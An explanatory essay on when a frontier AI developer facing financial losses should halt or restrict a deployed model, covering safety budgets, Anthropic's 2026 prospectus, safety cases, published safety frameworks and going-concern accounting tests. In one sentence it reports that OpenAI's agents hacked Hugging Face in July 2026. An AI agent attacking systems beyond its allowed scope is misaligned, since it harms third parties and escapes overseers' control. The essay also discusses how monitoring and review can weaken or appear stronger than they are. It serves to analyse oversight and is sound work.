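# When a frontier AI developer loses money: criteria for halting or continuing a deployed model

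## What a major loss is, and what a running model needs money for

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains and offers AI models at or near the highest current capability. It deploys a model by making the trained model available to customers or its own staff, and it must keep spending on safety for as long as the model runs. It has to monitor the model's use, investigate suspicious activity, protect the model from theft, respond to incidents and test the model again as new uses appear. The money, staff and computing power for this work make up the safety budget.

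Suppose thousands of businesses rely on such a model and its developer suffers a major loss, such as a failed funding round, a court order to pay heavy damages, or a backer's withdrawal of a pledge. The safety budget for the next six months is now a third short, but the model still works and still earns fees. The chief executive, the board or a regulator must decide whether to leave it running, restrict it or halt it, and there is no established rule for making that choice. The right choice depends largely on what the missing money was meant to pay for and what kind of loss it was.

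### What the safety budget pays for

A developer cannot finish its safety work before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave two reasons in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Testing before release misses some dangers because certain failures appear only when the model interacts with real users, including hostile ones, and with other software. A deployed model can also become more capable without retraining when outsiders connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it, so test results from release day become outdated.

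The work that continues after release includes:

- automated monitoring, which logs activity and filters dangerous requests and outputs, and which needs computing power alongside the model;
- human review of what the automated systems flag, by analysts who also adjust the alerts so that false alarms do not bury real ones;
- threat intelligence, meaning reports on the methods attackers are using elsewhere, which mostly come from security vendors, community organisations and governments;
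- incident response, by staff who can analyse an attack, cut off the users behind it, warn customers and authorities, and restore service;
- security for the model itself, since a thief who copies it escapes every control the developer has placed on access;
- repeated testing, some of it by outside specialists in fields such as biology.

As a template for much of this, O'Brien and colleagues suggested the security operations centre, a dedicated team that typically works around the clock.

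We can only infer which of these would fail first from how a developer pays for each. Outside testing and purchased intelligence look most exposed, because the company can decline to renew a contract with no visible effect the next day. Human review probably follows, as a hiring freeze reduces round-the-clock cover to office hours and the queue of flagged cases grows. Incident response is standby capacity, so a cut there shows only when an incident occurs. Automated filters would likely last longest, because they run with the model and somebody would have to switch them off, but they would still become less effective. In one scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, attackers find new ways past a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. A company with fewer staff would reach that point sooner.

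If this order is roughly right, customers would not notice if a developer halved a model's safety budget. A developer that waited for a visible failure before acting would act only after the harm had occurred.

### Four kinds of shortfall

When a headline reports that an AI company has lost billions, it may refer to any of four quite different things.

A company makes an accounting loss when its expenses exceed its income over some period, under accounting rules. Some of those expenses are changes in the estimated value of what it owns or owes, and no money leaves the company when those values change. A company is short of cash when it cannot pay its bills as they fall due, which can happen even when its accounts show a profit.

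A reserve is money that a company has set aside for a stated need and may not use for ordinary spending. It falls short when it holds less than that need requires, even if the company has plenty of cash elsewhere. A nearly bankrupt developer could still have a full reserve for running its safeguards. A developer without such a reserve has to pay for its safeguards from the same money as everything else it does.

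Promised funding may also fail to arrive, or turn out to carry conditions. For example, under a deal of March 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, may issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom, a chip supplier, to cover payments on leased equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which retells a Fortune report. The standard interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic also warned investors that its partners might fail to raise the money for chips it has contracted to use, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

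A broken promise can leave a developer short of cash within weeks and under pressure to spend any reserve, but an accounting loss may have neither effect.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

The best worked example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before its first sale of shares to the public. The example is useful because the headline loss was very large but meant little. So far as its published finances show, Anthropic was not short of money for safeguards at the time.

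In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made a net loss of $80.748 billion on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Of that loss, $72.388 billion was a change in the value of financing instruments, chiefly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 on a note exchangeable for shares worth $100, and the company's valuation then rises by 80%. The note now gives a claim on shares worth $180, and a company that carries the note at its current value must record the extra $80 as a loss, even though it has spent nothing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains the $72.4 billion the same way.

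If investors had lowered Anthropic's valuation, the same rule would have produced a gain just as raising money was becoming harder. The headline figure can therefore mislead people who treat it as a warning about safeguards.

The operating loss and the cash balance are more informative. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million for the half-year. Cash and short-term investments stood at $131.651 billion on 30 June. The newsletter thezvi compared that balance with the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised in total, and put the half-year's cash flow at positive $3.9 billion.

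Even an operating loss can include charges that involve no cash. On 2 November Anthropic reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported two causes. One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which was larger than the loss. The other was spending on computing power that Anthropic had bought at short notice, for much more than it pays under its long contracts. The net loss for the first nine months reached $104 billion, of which about $94 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

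The amended filing also disclosed Anthropic's spending commitments, which bear much more directly on safeguards. They totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The Standard reported that Anthropic expected to incur about $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030 and owed $69.8 billion within 12 months of 30 September. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the part due in the year to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $895.4 billion excluded an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other payments because those contracts fix no dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

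Some of these commitments are easier to cancel than others. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports that an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus covered $518 billion in commitments, and that Anthropic told investors about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. That percentage may not hold for the later total. If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it agreed to, it must pay the difference, but its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI were largely cancelable on 90 days' notice.

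Anthropic's customers have made no commitments on that scale. In June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that business customers who pay by usage supplied roughly 80% of first-half revenue, and that much of the company's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

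Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), enough to cover the commitments due in the following year nearly twice over. But those commitments roughly equalled a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace (about $68 billion), so if growth stopped and the cash ran down, little would be left for anything else.

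Fixed commitments push a developer's cuts toward safeguards. When revenue drops, the developer must still pay for the computing power it has reserved. Halting a model does not reduce that bill, and it ends the income from the model's fees. Savings must come from spending that is not fixed by contract, such as salaries, outside testers and services bought by the month, and much of the safety budget is spending of this kind.

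However, a developer with finances like Anthropic's could shrink its training of new models and use the freed capacity, already paid for, to monitor the old ones, though it might not choose to. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion first-half computing bill on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After the cost of serving customers, an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue remained, before partner fees and marketing. But Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool and does not disclose how it divides it, and none of these figures separates out the cost of safeguards.

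The share sale then removed any near-term doubt about cash. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The company itself was selling about 956 million of them, for some $79.4 billion before fees. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, reported a total of $107.3 billion, including a private placement of $26 billion and the shares that the co-founders sold. Adding Anthropic's part of the proceeds to its September balance gives around $237 billion, more than three times the commitments due within the year.

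Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company's improved finances strengthened its resolve to pace its training and deployment for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This statement of intent does not create a reserve for safeguards. Money from a share sale goes into the general account and becomes a reserve only when the directors set part of it aside for that purpose.

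### Between full service and shutdown

A developer that cannot pay for all its safeguards has options besides keeping the model running unchanged or shutting it down. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues sorted a developer's options into five classes, which they called deployment corrections. They designed the list for dangerous behaviour or misuse, so applying it to a financial shortfall extends it beyond its original purpose.

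| Correction | What the developer does | Probable effect on money (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain people or groups, or keeps access only for an approved list | Fewer accounts to watch, but vetting them takes staff |
| Limits on volume | Caps the number of prompts, users or applications | Less activity to review, and lower usage fees |
| Limits on functions | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can handle at once, curbs its ability to act alone | Fewer kinds of misuse to look for, but each change needs engineering and testing |
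| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions, cuts the model off from other software | Less harm from a missed incident, but enforcement requires knowing the customers |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model from the market, cuts its power, bars its return until an independent review approves, or destroys it | No use left to monitor and no income; a stored model still needs guarding |

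Shutdown in this scheme covers a suspension, which the developer can later lift, and a permanent withdrawal. A developer can also combine the classes. In one scenario, a company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, a company considers keeping access for approved customers but removes the model altogether because it decides that attackers could hijack their accounts.

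The real shutdowns that O'Brien and colleagues knew of were easy because other businesses had not yet built much on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to become more reluctant to withdraw a model as customers came to depend on it. Anthropic has told investors that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", in a passage that appears in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). All five classes depend on the developer still controlling access, so they are largely useless for a model that anyone can download.

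The more targeted corrections on this list need analysts who can tell which users, functions or uses are causing the trouble, and a company short of funds may already have let those people go. Cutting the power is the crudest option but needs hardly anyone, so it may be the only one that a developer can still carry out competently if it delays too long.

### Five views on how to decide

Some people think a developer's finances are irrelevant, and that it should halt a model when it can no longer show, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Others would use the going-concern test from accounting, which assesses whether a company can meet its obligations over roughly the next year, and would act when there is "substantial doubt" that it can. Supporters of financial triggers would set a threshold in advance, such as a minimum number of months of safety funding in hand, and require the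 company to act once it crosses that threshold. Others would leave the decision to the board, relying on the directors' judgement and legal duties. In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, those duties include balancing shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Still others distrust any decision by a company that needs the model's income, and would give an outside authority the power to order a halt.

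## Deciding on the safety evidence alone

Those who would decide on safety evidence alone think a developer may run a model only while it can show that the risk is acceptable. In their view, the developer's profits or losses don't change what counts as acceptable, because people harmed by a model are no better off if its developer was solvent at the time.

The danger a model poses depends on what it can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work. Money affects that danger only by paying for safeguards, so a board can examine the safeguards directly instead of the accounts. Anthropic's huge accounting loss in the first half of 2026 was not a reason to halt any deployment, because it apparently didn't reduce monitoring. A developer that had dismissed its reviewers would have a reason to halt even if it were making record profits.

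Managers also most want to hear that the risk is acceptable when the company is short of money. If they are allowed to weigh income against risk, they will do so when income is scarcest, and much of the extra risk will fall on people who had no say in the decision. If the company sets a risk limit in advance and makes no allowance for revenue, managers have less room to argue for an exception.

Requiring a developer to show that its model is safe also prevents it from gaining time by cutting its monitoring. A developer that monitors less usually loses the ability to tell whether its model has become dangerous, so if it had to halt only on evidence of danger, it could keep the model running longer. When it must produce evidence of safety, it loses the right to run the model if it stops collecting that evidence. This is probably the best argument for deciding on safety evidence alone, and it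 matters most for a company that is short of money.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have similarly proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a new model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce this.

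### How a safety case works

Safety evidence is usually presented as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and a safety case is one way to do it.

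Suppose a developer offers a model to businesses. Its automated filters flag 10,000 dangerous sessions a year, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack, and staff review 95% of them in time to cut off the user.

The safety case begins with a claim, which must name the system, its use and the limit on harm, because "the model is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "This model, offered to business customers on our own servers, will lead to no more than one serious harm a year on average."

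An argument then connects the claim to the facts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, that controls would prevent harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The developer in the example makes the second argument, relying on its filters and reviewers.

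The evidence is whatever supports each step. Here it would include the review logs, tests of the filters, and a study of past misses. From that study, the developer estimates that one in 1,000 unreviewed sessions leads to serious harm.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the filters will keep catching what they caught in testing, that the number of dangerous sessions will stay near 10,000, and that the reviewers will still be employed.

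Finally, the developer writes down when the safety case lapses. If an assumption fails or a test result becomes too old, the developer must repair the case, restrict the model or halt the model.

Arguing that a model is incapable of serious harm costs little apart from occasional retesting, while a safety case that relies on controls needs money every day. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on inability, so their safety cases depend more on the safety budget. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company classed its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, its highest level, in September 2026 because with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious attacks, so it needed stronger safeguards.

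### What a budget cut does to the case

To find the expected harm in the invented example, multiply the flagged sessions by the share that nobody reviews in time, and then by the chance that an unreviewed session leads to serious harm:

10,000 × 5% × 1/1,000 = 0.5 serious harms a year

That is half the limit. The developer then suffers a major loss and cuts its review team, which can now cover only 60% of the sessions. Staff miss 4,000 sessions a year, and the expected harm rises to 4. The model and its customers have not changed, but the claim in the safety case is now false.

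The same calculation gives a minimum budget. A limit of one harm a year allows 1,000 unreviewed sessions, so staff must review at least 9,000 sessions, or 90%. If each review costs $300 (also an invented figure), the developer needs $2.7 million a year. It was spending $2.85 million before the cuts, so a cut of just over 5% would bring spending down to the minimum. If the developer cut the review budget by a third, staff would review about 63% of sessions, and the expected number of harms would rise to about 3.7 a year.

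The developer could also get back under the limit by restricting access instead of halting the model. With staff for 6,000 reviews a year, it could exclude users until the filters flagged no more than 7,000 sessions a year, which again leaves at most 1,000 unreviewed. It would need to halt the model only if it could not restrict access that far, or no longer had anyone who could work out which users to exclude.

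Waiting to see whether harm occurs would be a poor substitute for this calculation, because three months without harm after the cuts would be only weak evidence of safety. If harms occur independently at an average of four a year, there is about a 37% chance that three months pass without one.

The one in 1,000 figure is the least certain number in the example. If the true figure is one in 500, the developer was already at its limit before the cuts. If it is one in 5,000, the expected harm at 60% coverage is 0.8 and the developer can continue. Reviewers would presumably read the worst-looking sessions first, which would lower the risk from those they never reach. Plausible values for this figure support very different minimum budgets, and a developer short of money would be tempted to choose one that allows a low budget. It should therefore settle on a value before any shortfall.

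Review coverage can also look better than it is. Suppose the filters deteriorate too and flag only 6,000 of the 10,000 dangerous sessions. The remaining staff can review all 6,000, so the developer records 100% coverage while 4,000 dangerous sessions go unseen. To catch this, testers must send in dangerous test requests and count how many get through. If outsiders do that testing, a struggling company may already have cancelled it.

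OpenAI's monitoring gives some idea of the burden that safety measures place on a developer in practice. OpenAI expanded the monitoring in August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When an alert suggests a serious security violation, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training, testing and any use of Astra with tools.

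A deadline like this helps when staff are scarce. If too few people are available to judge the alerts, the deadline should lead to more pauses, provided somebody is still on duty to order them. Without a deadline, the alerts would pile up while the model kept running.

### OpenAI's safety cases so far

OpenAI has moved toward requiring safety cases, though mainly for models in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

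OpenAI's guidelines include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and live monitoring that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses a run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, lists the management steps, which include recording dissent, getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and keeping the ability to pause or roll back a run. It also calls for the board and technical staff to have vetoes, and expresses doubt that all these steps together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

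OpenAI says the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models that its staff or customers already use. They are therefore a precedent for the kind of rule a deployed model would need, but they do not include such a rule.

OpenAI has since made part of the idea a working requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop such a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, and if the system itself fails, it blocks all the jobs it oversees. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that serve customers. It can therefore halt a deployed model quickly, but having these systems does not determine when it must do so.

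OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. These reviews work for a model that is moving toward release, but cuts to the safeguards on a model that customers have used for a year would not trigger one, because that model has no further stage to reach. The company also said that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, but this would help only if someone were required to act when the monitoring was reduced.

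According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments also cover models in training and internal use. Apollo's team has six people working for four months.

### What the published frameworks say about halting

Most large developers have published safety frameworks that cover deployed models. These frameworks name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and describe the safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness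 Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve safety policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. METR defined the deployment conditions as commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer can put the right safeguards in place.

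That definition fits a model whose capabilities outgrow its safeguards. In a funding shortfall, the safeguards weaken while the model stays the same. The resulting gap is just as dangerous, and a board that took its framework seriously would treat the two cases alike. But a board that wanted to keep the model deployed could say that the model had crossed no new threshold.

METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had described what the frameworks contained without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments received more credit than phrases such as "we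 may consider".

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy to stop when it could not achieve the safeguards it required. No company scored above 50% on it, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The four top scorers all had notable gaps:

| Developer | Commitment on halting | Weakness according to Stelling and colleagues |
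|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halts further development at Critical capability | No provision for withdrawing a deployed model |
| Anthropic | Pauses training of more capable models; withdraws a deployed model as a last resort | Weaker language about deployment, such as acting promptly to reduce interim risk |
| Meta | Stops development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
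| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Optional, and only for risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

These low scores are compatible with METR's count of nine, because METR recorded whether a commitment existed, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firm it was. As Stelling and colleagues read the policies, none of the twelve companies had clearly bound itself to withdraw a deployed model when its safeguards became inadequate.

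Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed themselves to judge their risk relative to that of competitors. If a rival had a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it was adding little to the total risk. A developer that could no longer afford its safeguards would have a financial reason to use such a clause.

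These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one with a more detailed document. They could check whether a company had described a process, but not whether it worked. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

Several of the texts have changed since the scoring closed. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September Google added a tier of tracked capability levels below its critical ones and raised its security requirement for three types of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses its newest model against both tiers.

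OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. The new framework applies to models already deployed externally, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The scores therefore describe the frameworks of 2025, and the wording from Meta and xAI in the table also dates from that year.

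Neither comparison identifies a shortage of money as a ground for halting. None of METR's nine common elements concerns a developer's finances, and Stelling and colleagues mention no such ground in their account of the halting commitments. They do quote Meta on "financial constraints", but the remark is about how much money attackers have. The comparisons are weaker evidence than a search of every framework's full text, and they do not cover the 2026 revisions. Developers do have a duty under European rules to put adequate resources into managing risk, but that duty does not include halting a model when the funds run out.

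A framework could cover a funding shortfall without mentioning money. If a company promises to run a model only with certain safeguards, it breaks that promise if it keeps running the model after it stops paying for them, whatever the reason. Supporters of deciding on safety evidence alone would say that a framework should work this way. But the promise has to be specific enough that people can tell when the company has broken it.

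### Problems in practice

Most of the promises are less precise. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past the filters. xAI defined harm from misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no company stated what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. The invented developer could calculate a minimum budget only because it had a limit of one harm a year. Without such a limit, a board cannot work out from the evidence how much it can safely cut.

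Loose wording also makes results hard for outsiders to interpret. Google reported that hostile testing of Gemini 4 Argon had "satisfied required launch thresholds". In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi noted this with some unease, and often could not tell what the scores in Google's safety report meant.

Numerical capability limits help only if outsiders can check the numbers. Altman and Brockman would base their limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's own chief scientist conceded that laboratories would struggle to compare their perplexity values. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A developer can solve part of this problem by choosing its own limits and publishing the method, but it has to do so while it can still afford strict limits.

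Evidence also goes out of date. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, Anthropic had committed to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. Naver planned to repeat its own every three months, or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this point. Ten scored that low on tracking changes in outside risks, such as attackers' capabilities, and nine on watching for new risks after deployment.

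A developer in financial trouble could keep relying on safety tests it ran when it had more money. Putting an expiry date on test results would prevent this. If each result lapsed after, say, three months, a company that could not pay for new tests would lose its safety evidence on a known date, and nobody would have to prove that the model had become more dangerous.

A harder problem is that the company may lay off the people who would notice the lapse. In the invented example, somebody has to calculate that staff now review only 60% of the sessions, then tell the executives who ordered the cuts that they must restrict the model. Few of the frameworks protect such a person. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

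A developer could automate some of this work by sending review coverage directly to the board each week and programming its systems to restrict access if the figure fell below 90% or failed to arrive. Control Room similarly blocks jobs when it stops working. But somebody could still change the program, so the developer would need to pay an outsider in advance to check it.

The most serious difficulty with ignoring the accounts is timing. A safety case can hold today even though the money behind it runs out next month. In the example, the developer is within its limit at 91% coverage, even if half of the reviewers' contracts are about to expire and it can't afford to renew them. Supporters of the view can reply that the safety case should include the assumption that there will be enough reviewers in the coming months as well as today, and should lapse if that becomes doubtful. That is sensible,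 but somebody would then have to read the accounts to check the assumption.

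## The going-concern test, and what it leaves out

A company normally prepares its accounts on the assumption that it is a going concern, meaning that it will keep trading and meet its obligations as they fall due. Its managers must test that assumption before they publish the accounts. Supporters of using this test to decide when to halt a model can say that it covers the year ahead, that outside auditors review it, and that it discounts plans the managers merely hope will work. But accountants designed it to help investors and lenders judge whether they will get their money back, and a developer can pass it by dismissing the people who monitor its models.

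### The US test

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issued the current test, now part of the standard ASC 205-40, in August 2014. It covers public and non-public companies, according to WilmerHale's *FASB Issues New Going Concern Standard*. Managers have had to apply it to annual accounts for periods ending after 15 December 2016, and to interim accounts since then.

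Managers first consider the company's problems together, because several modest ones can cause a company to fail even if it would survive any one of them. They weigh its current finances, the obligations due within the year and the funds it needs to keep operating, according to Stork's *Going Concern*. Substantial doubt exists when it is probable that the company will fail to meet its obligations at some point in the year after it issues the accounts. Morgan Lewis' *FASB Defines Management's Going Concern Assessment and Disclosure Responsibilities* (2014) defines "probable" as likely. According to Moss Adams' *An Overview of Key Considerations When Adopting the FASB's Going Concern ASU*, managers must at this stage ignore any rescue plan they have not fully carried out.

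If there is substantial doubt, the managers may consider their plans for removing it. A plan counts only if management or the board has approved it, the company will probably carry it out effectively, and it will probably solve the problem. Plans to borrow, or to reduce or delay spending, can qualify. Even if the plans remove the doubt, the company must still make disclosures about it, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2014).

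### The international rule and the auditors

The US test differs from its international counterparts mostly in how far ahead someone must look. The international accounting rule has long been part of the standard IAS 1. It moves to IAS 8 for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and the IFRS Foundation's *Going concern* (2025) confirms that the wording of the requirements stays the same. Under the rule, managers must disclose "material uncertainties" that may cast significant doubt on the company's ability to continue operating.

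Auditors then make their own assessment. For companies listed in the United States, they follow *AS 2415*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In many other countries they follow ISA 570, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) revised after corporate failures raised questions about auditors' work. The IAASB (2025) said auditors must now examine management's method, assumptions and data even when nothing looks wrong, and watch for signs of bias.

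The table shows how far ahead the going-concern test extends under each standard for a company that approves and issues its accounts for calendar year 2027 on 1 March 2028.

| Standard | Who applies it | Period | In the example | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC 205-40 (US accounting) | Managers | One year from issue of the accounts | To 1 March 2029 | Annual periods ending after 15 December 2016 |
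| IAS 1, moving to IAS 8 (international accounting) | Managers | At least 12 months from the end of the financial year | To 31 December 2028 or later | In force; the move applies to years beginning on or after 1 January 2027 |
| AS 2415 (US auditing) | Auditors | Up to one year from the date of the accounts | To 31 December 2028 at the latest | Periods beginning on or after 1 January 1989 |
| ISA 570 (Revised 2024) (international auditing) | Auditors | At least 12 months from approval of the accounts | To 1 March 2029 or later | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |

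The managers of a US company must therefore look further ahead than AS 2415 requires the company's auditor to look. The Journal of Accountancy reported that after the accounting rule changed in 2014, PCAOB staff told auditors that the existing audit requirements still applied. The PCAOB has since opened a project to consider how to revise AS 2415.

The revised ISA 570 is also stricter about promised funding. If a company's plans depend on a backer's support, the auditor must obtain evidence that the backer intends to provide it and is able to, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), a national edition of the text. If a developer relies on a few large investors, it is sensible to ask whether they also intend to fund its safety budget and are able to.

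### What a warning does

A company must disclose a finding of substantial doubt. Its managers describe the problem and their plans in the notes to the accounts, and the auditor adds a paragraph to the audit report. Under ISA 570, the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the company has disclosed the uncertainty properly, but must give a qualified or adverse opinion if it hasn't.

None of the four standards requires a company to stop trading, let alone to switch off a product. Even the accounts stay on the usual basis until managers have decided to close the company or events have left them no choice. US companies change basis only when liquidation becomes "imminent" (Posner, 2014), which can be long after substantial doubt arises. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, companies change basis when managers intend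 to liquidate or cease trading, or have no realistic alternative.

An outside authority may not hear of the auditor's doubt directly, because ISA 570 does not itself require the auditor to report it. The standard does require an auditor who is considering a warning to check whether any law or ethical rule calls for such a report.

Lenders may impose harsher consequences than the standards do. They can withdraw credit lines, charge more or attach stricter conditions to their loans. This puts pressure on a developer to save money quickly, and the safety budget is one of the easier things to cut.

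### Passing by cutting safety

Suppose a developer has $6 billion in cash and expects to receive $20 billion over the next year. It owes $29.5 billion over the same period, including $3 billion for its safety programme. The managers have a signed credit line from a bank, and the board has approved a cut to safety staff. They also hope to complete a funding round, but no investor has signed.

| Item | $ billion |
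|---|---|
| Cash | 6.0 |
| Expected receipts | 20.0 |
| Obligations | −29.5 |
| **Gap** | **−3.5** |
| Committed credit line | 3.0 |
| Approved cut to safety staff | 1.0 |
| Unsigned funding round | 0.0 |
| **Margin after plans** | **0.5** |

The developer passes the test with $500 million to spare. The managers might reasonably count the credit line in the first step, since they have already signed it, but the company would still be $500 million short, so there would still be substantial doubt. Only the cut to safety staff removes that doubt. Saving the same amount on training or marketing would also have removed it, because every dollar counts equally in the test.

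An auditor has some grounds for questioning the cut to the safety team. AS 2415 tells auditors to consider the "possible direct or indirect effects of reduced or delayed expenditures". An auditor could ask whether a smaller team might lead to an incident that drives away customers or brings lawsuits. ISA 570 also lists serious cyberattacks, pending litigation and the loss of key staff among the events that may cast doubt on a company's future.

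If the cut raises the chance of a $10 billion incident during the year from 1% to 6%, the company's expected costs rise by $500 million, which would use up the whole margin. But a 6% chance is not probable, so under the US test the managers could pass the company without counting the incident. The definition in ISA 570 covers the size of a possible impact as well as its likelihood, which gives an auditor more room to object. Both approaches count only the company's own costs, so they leave out harm to people it never compensates.

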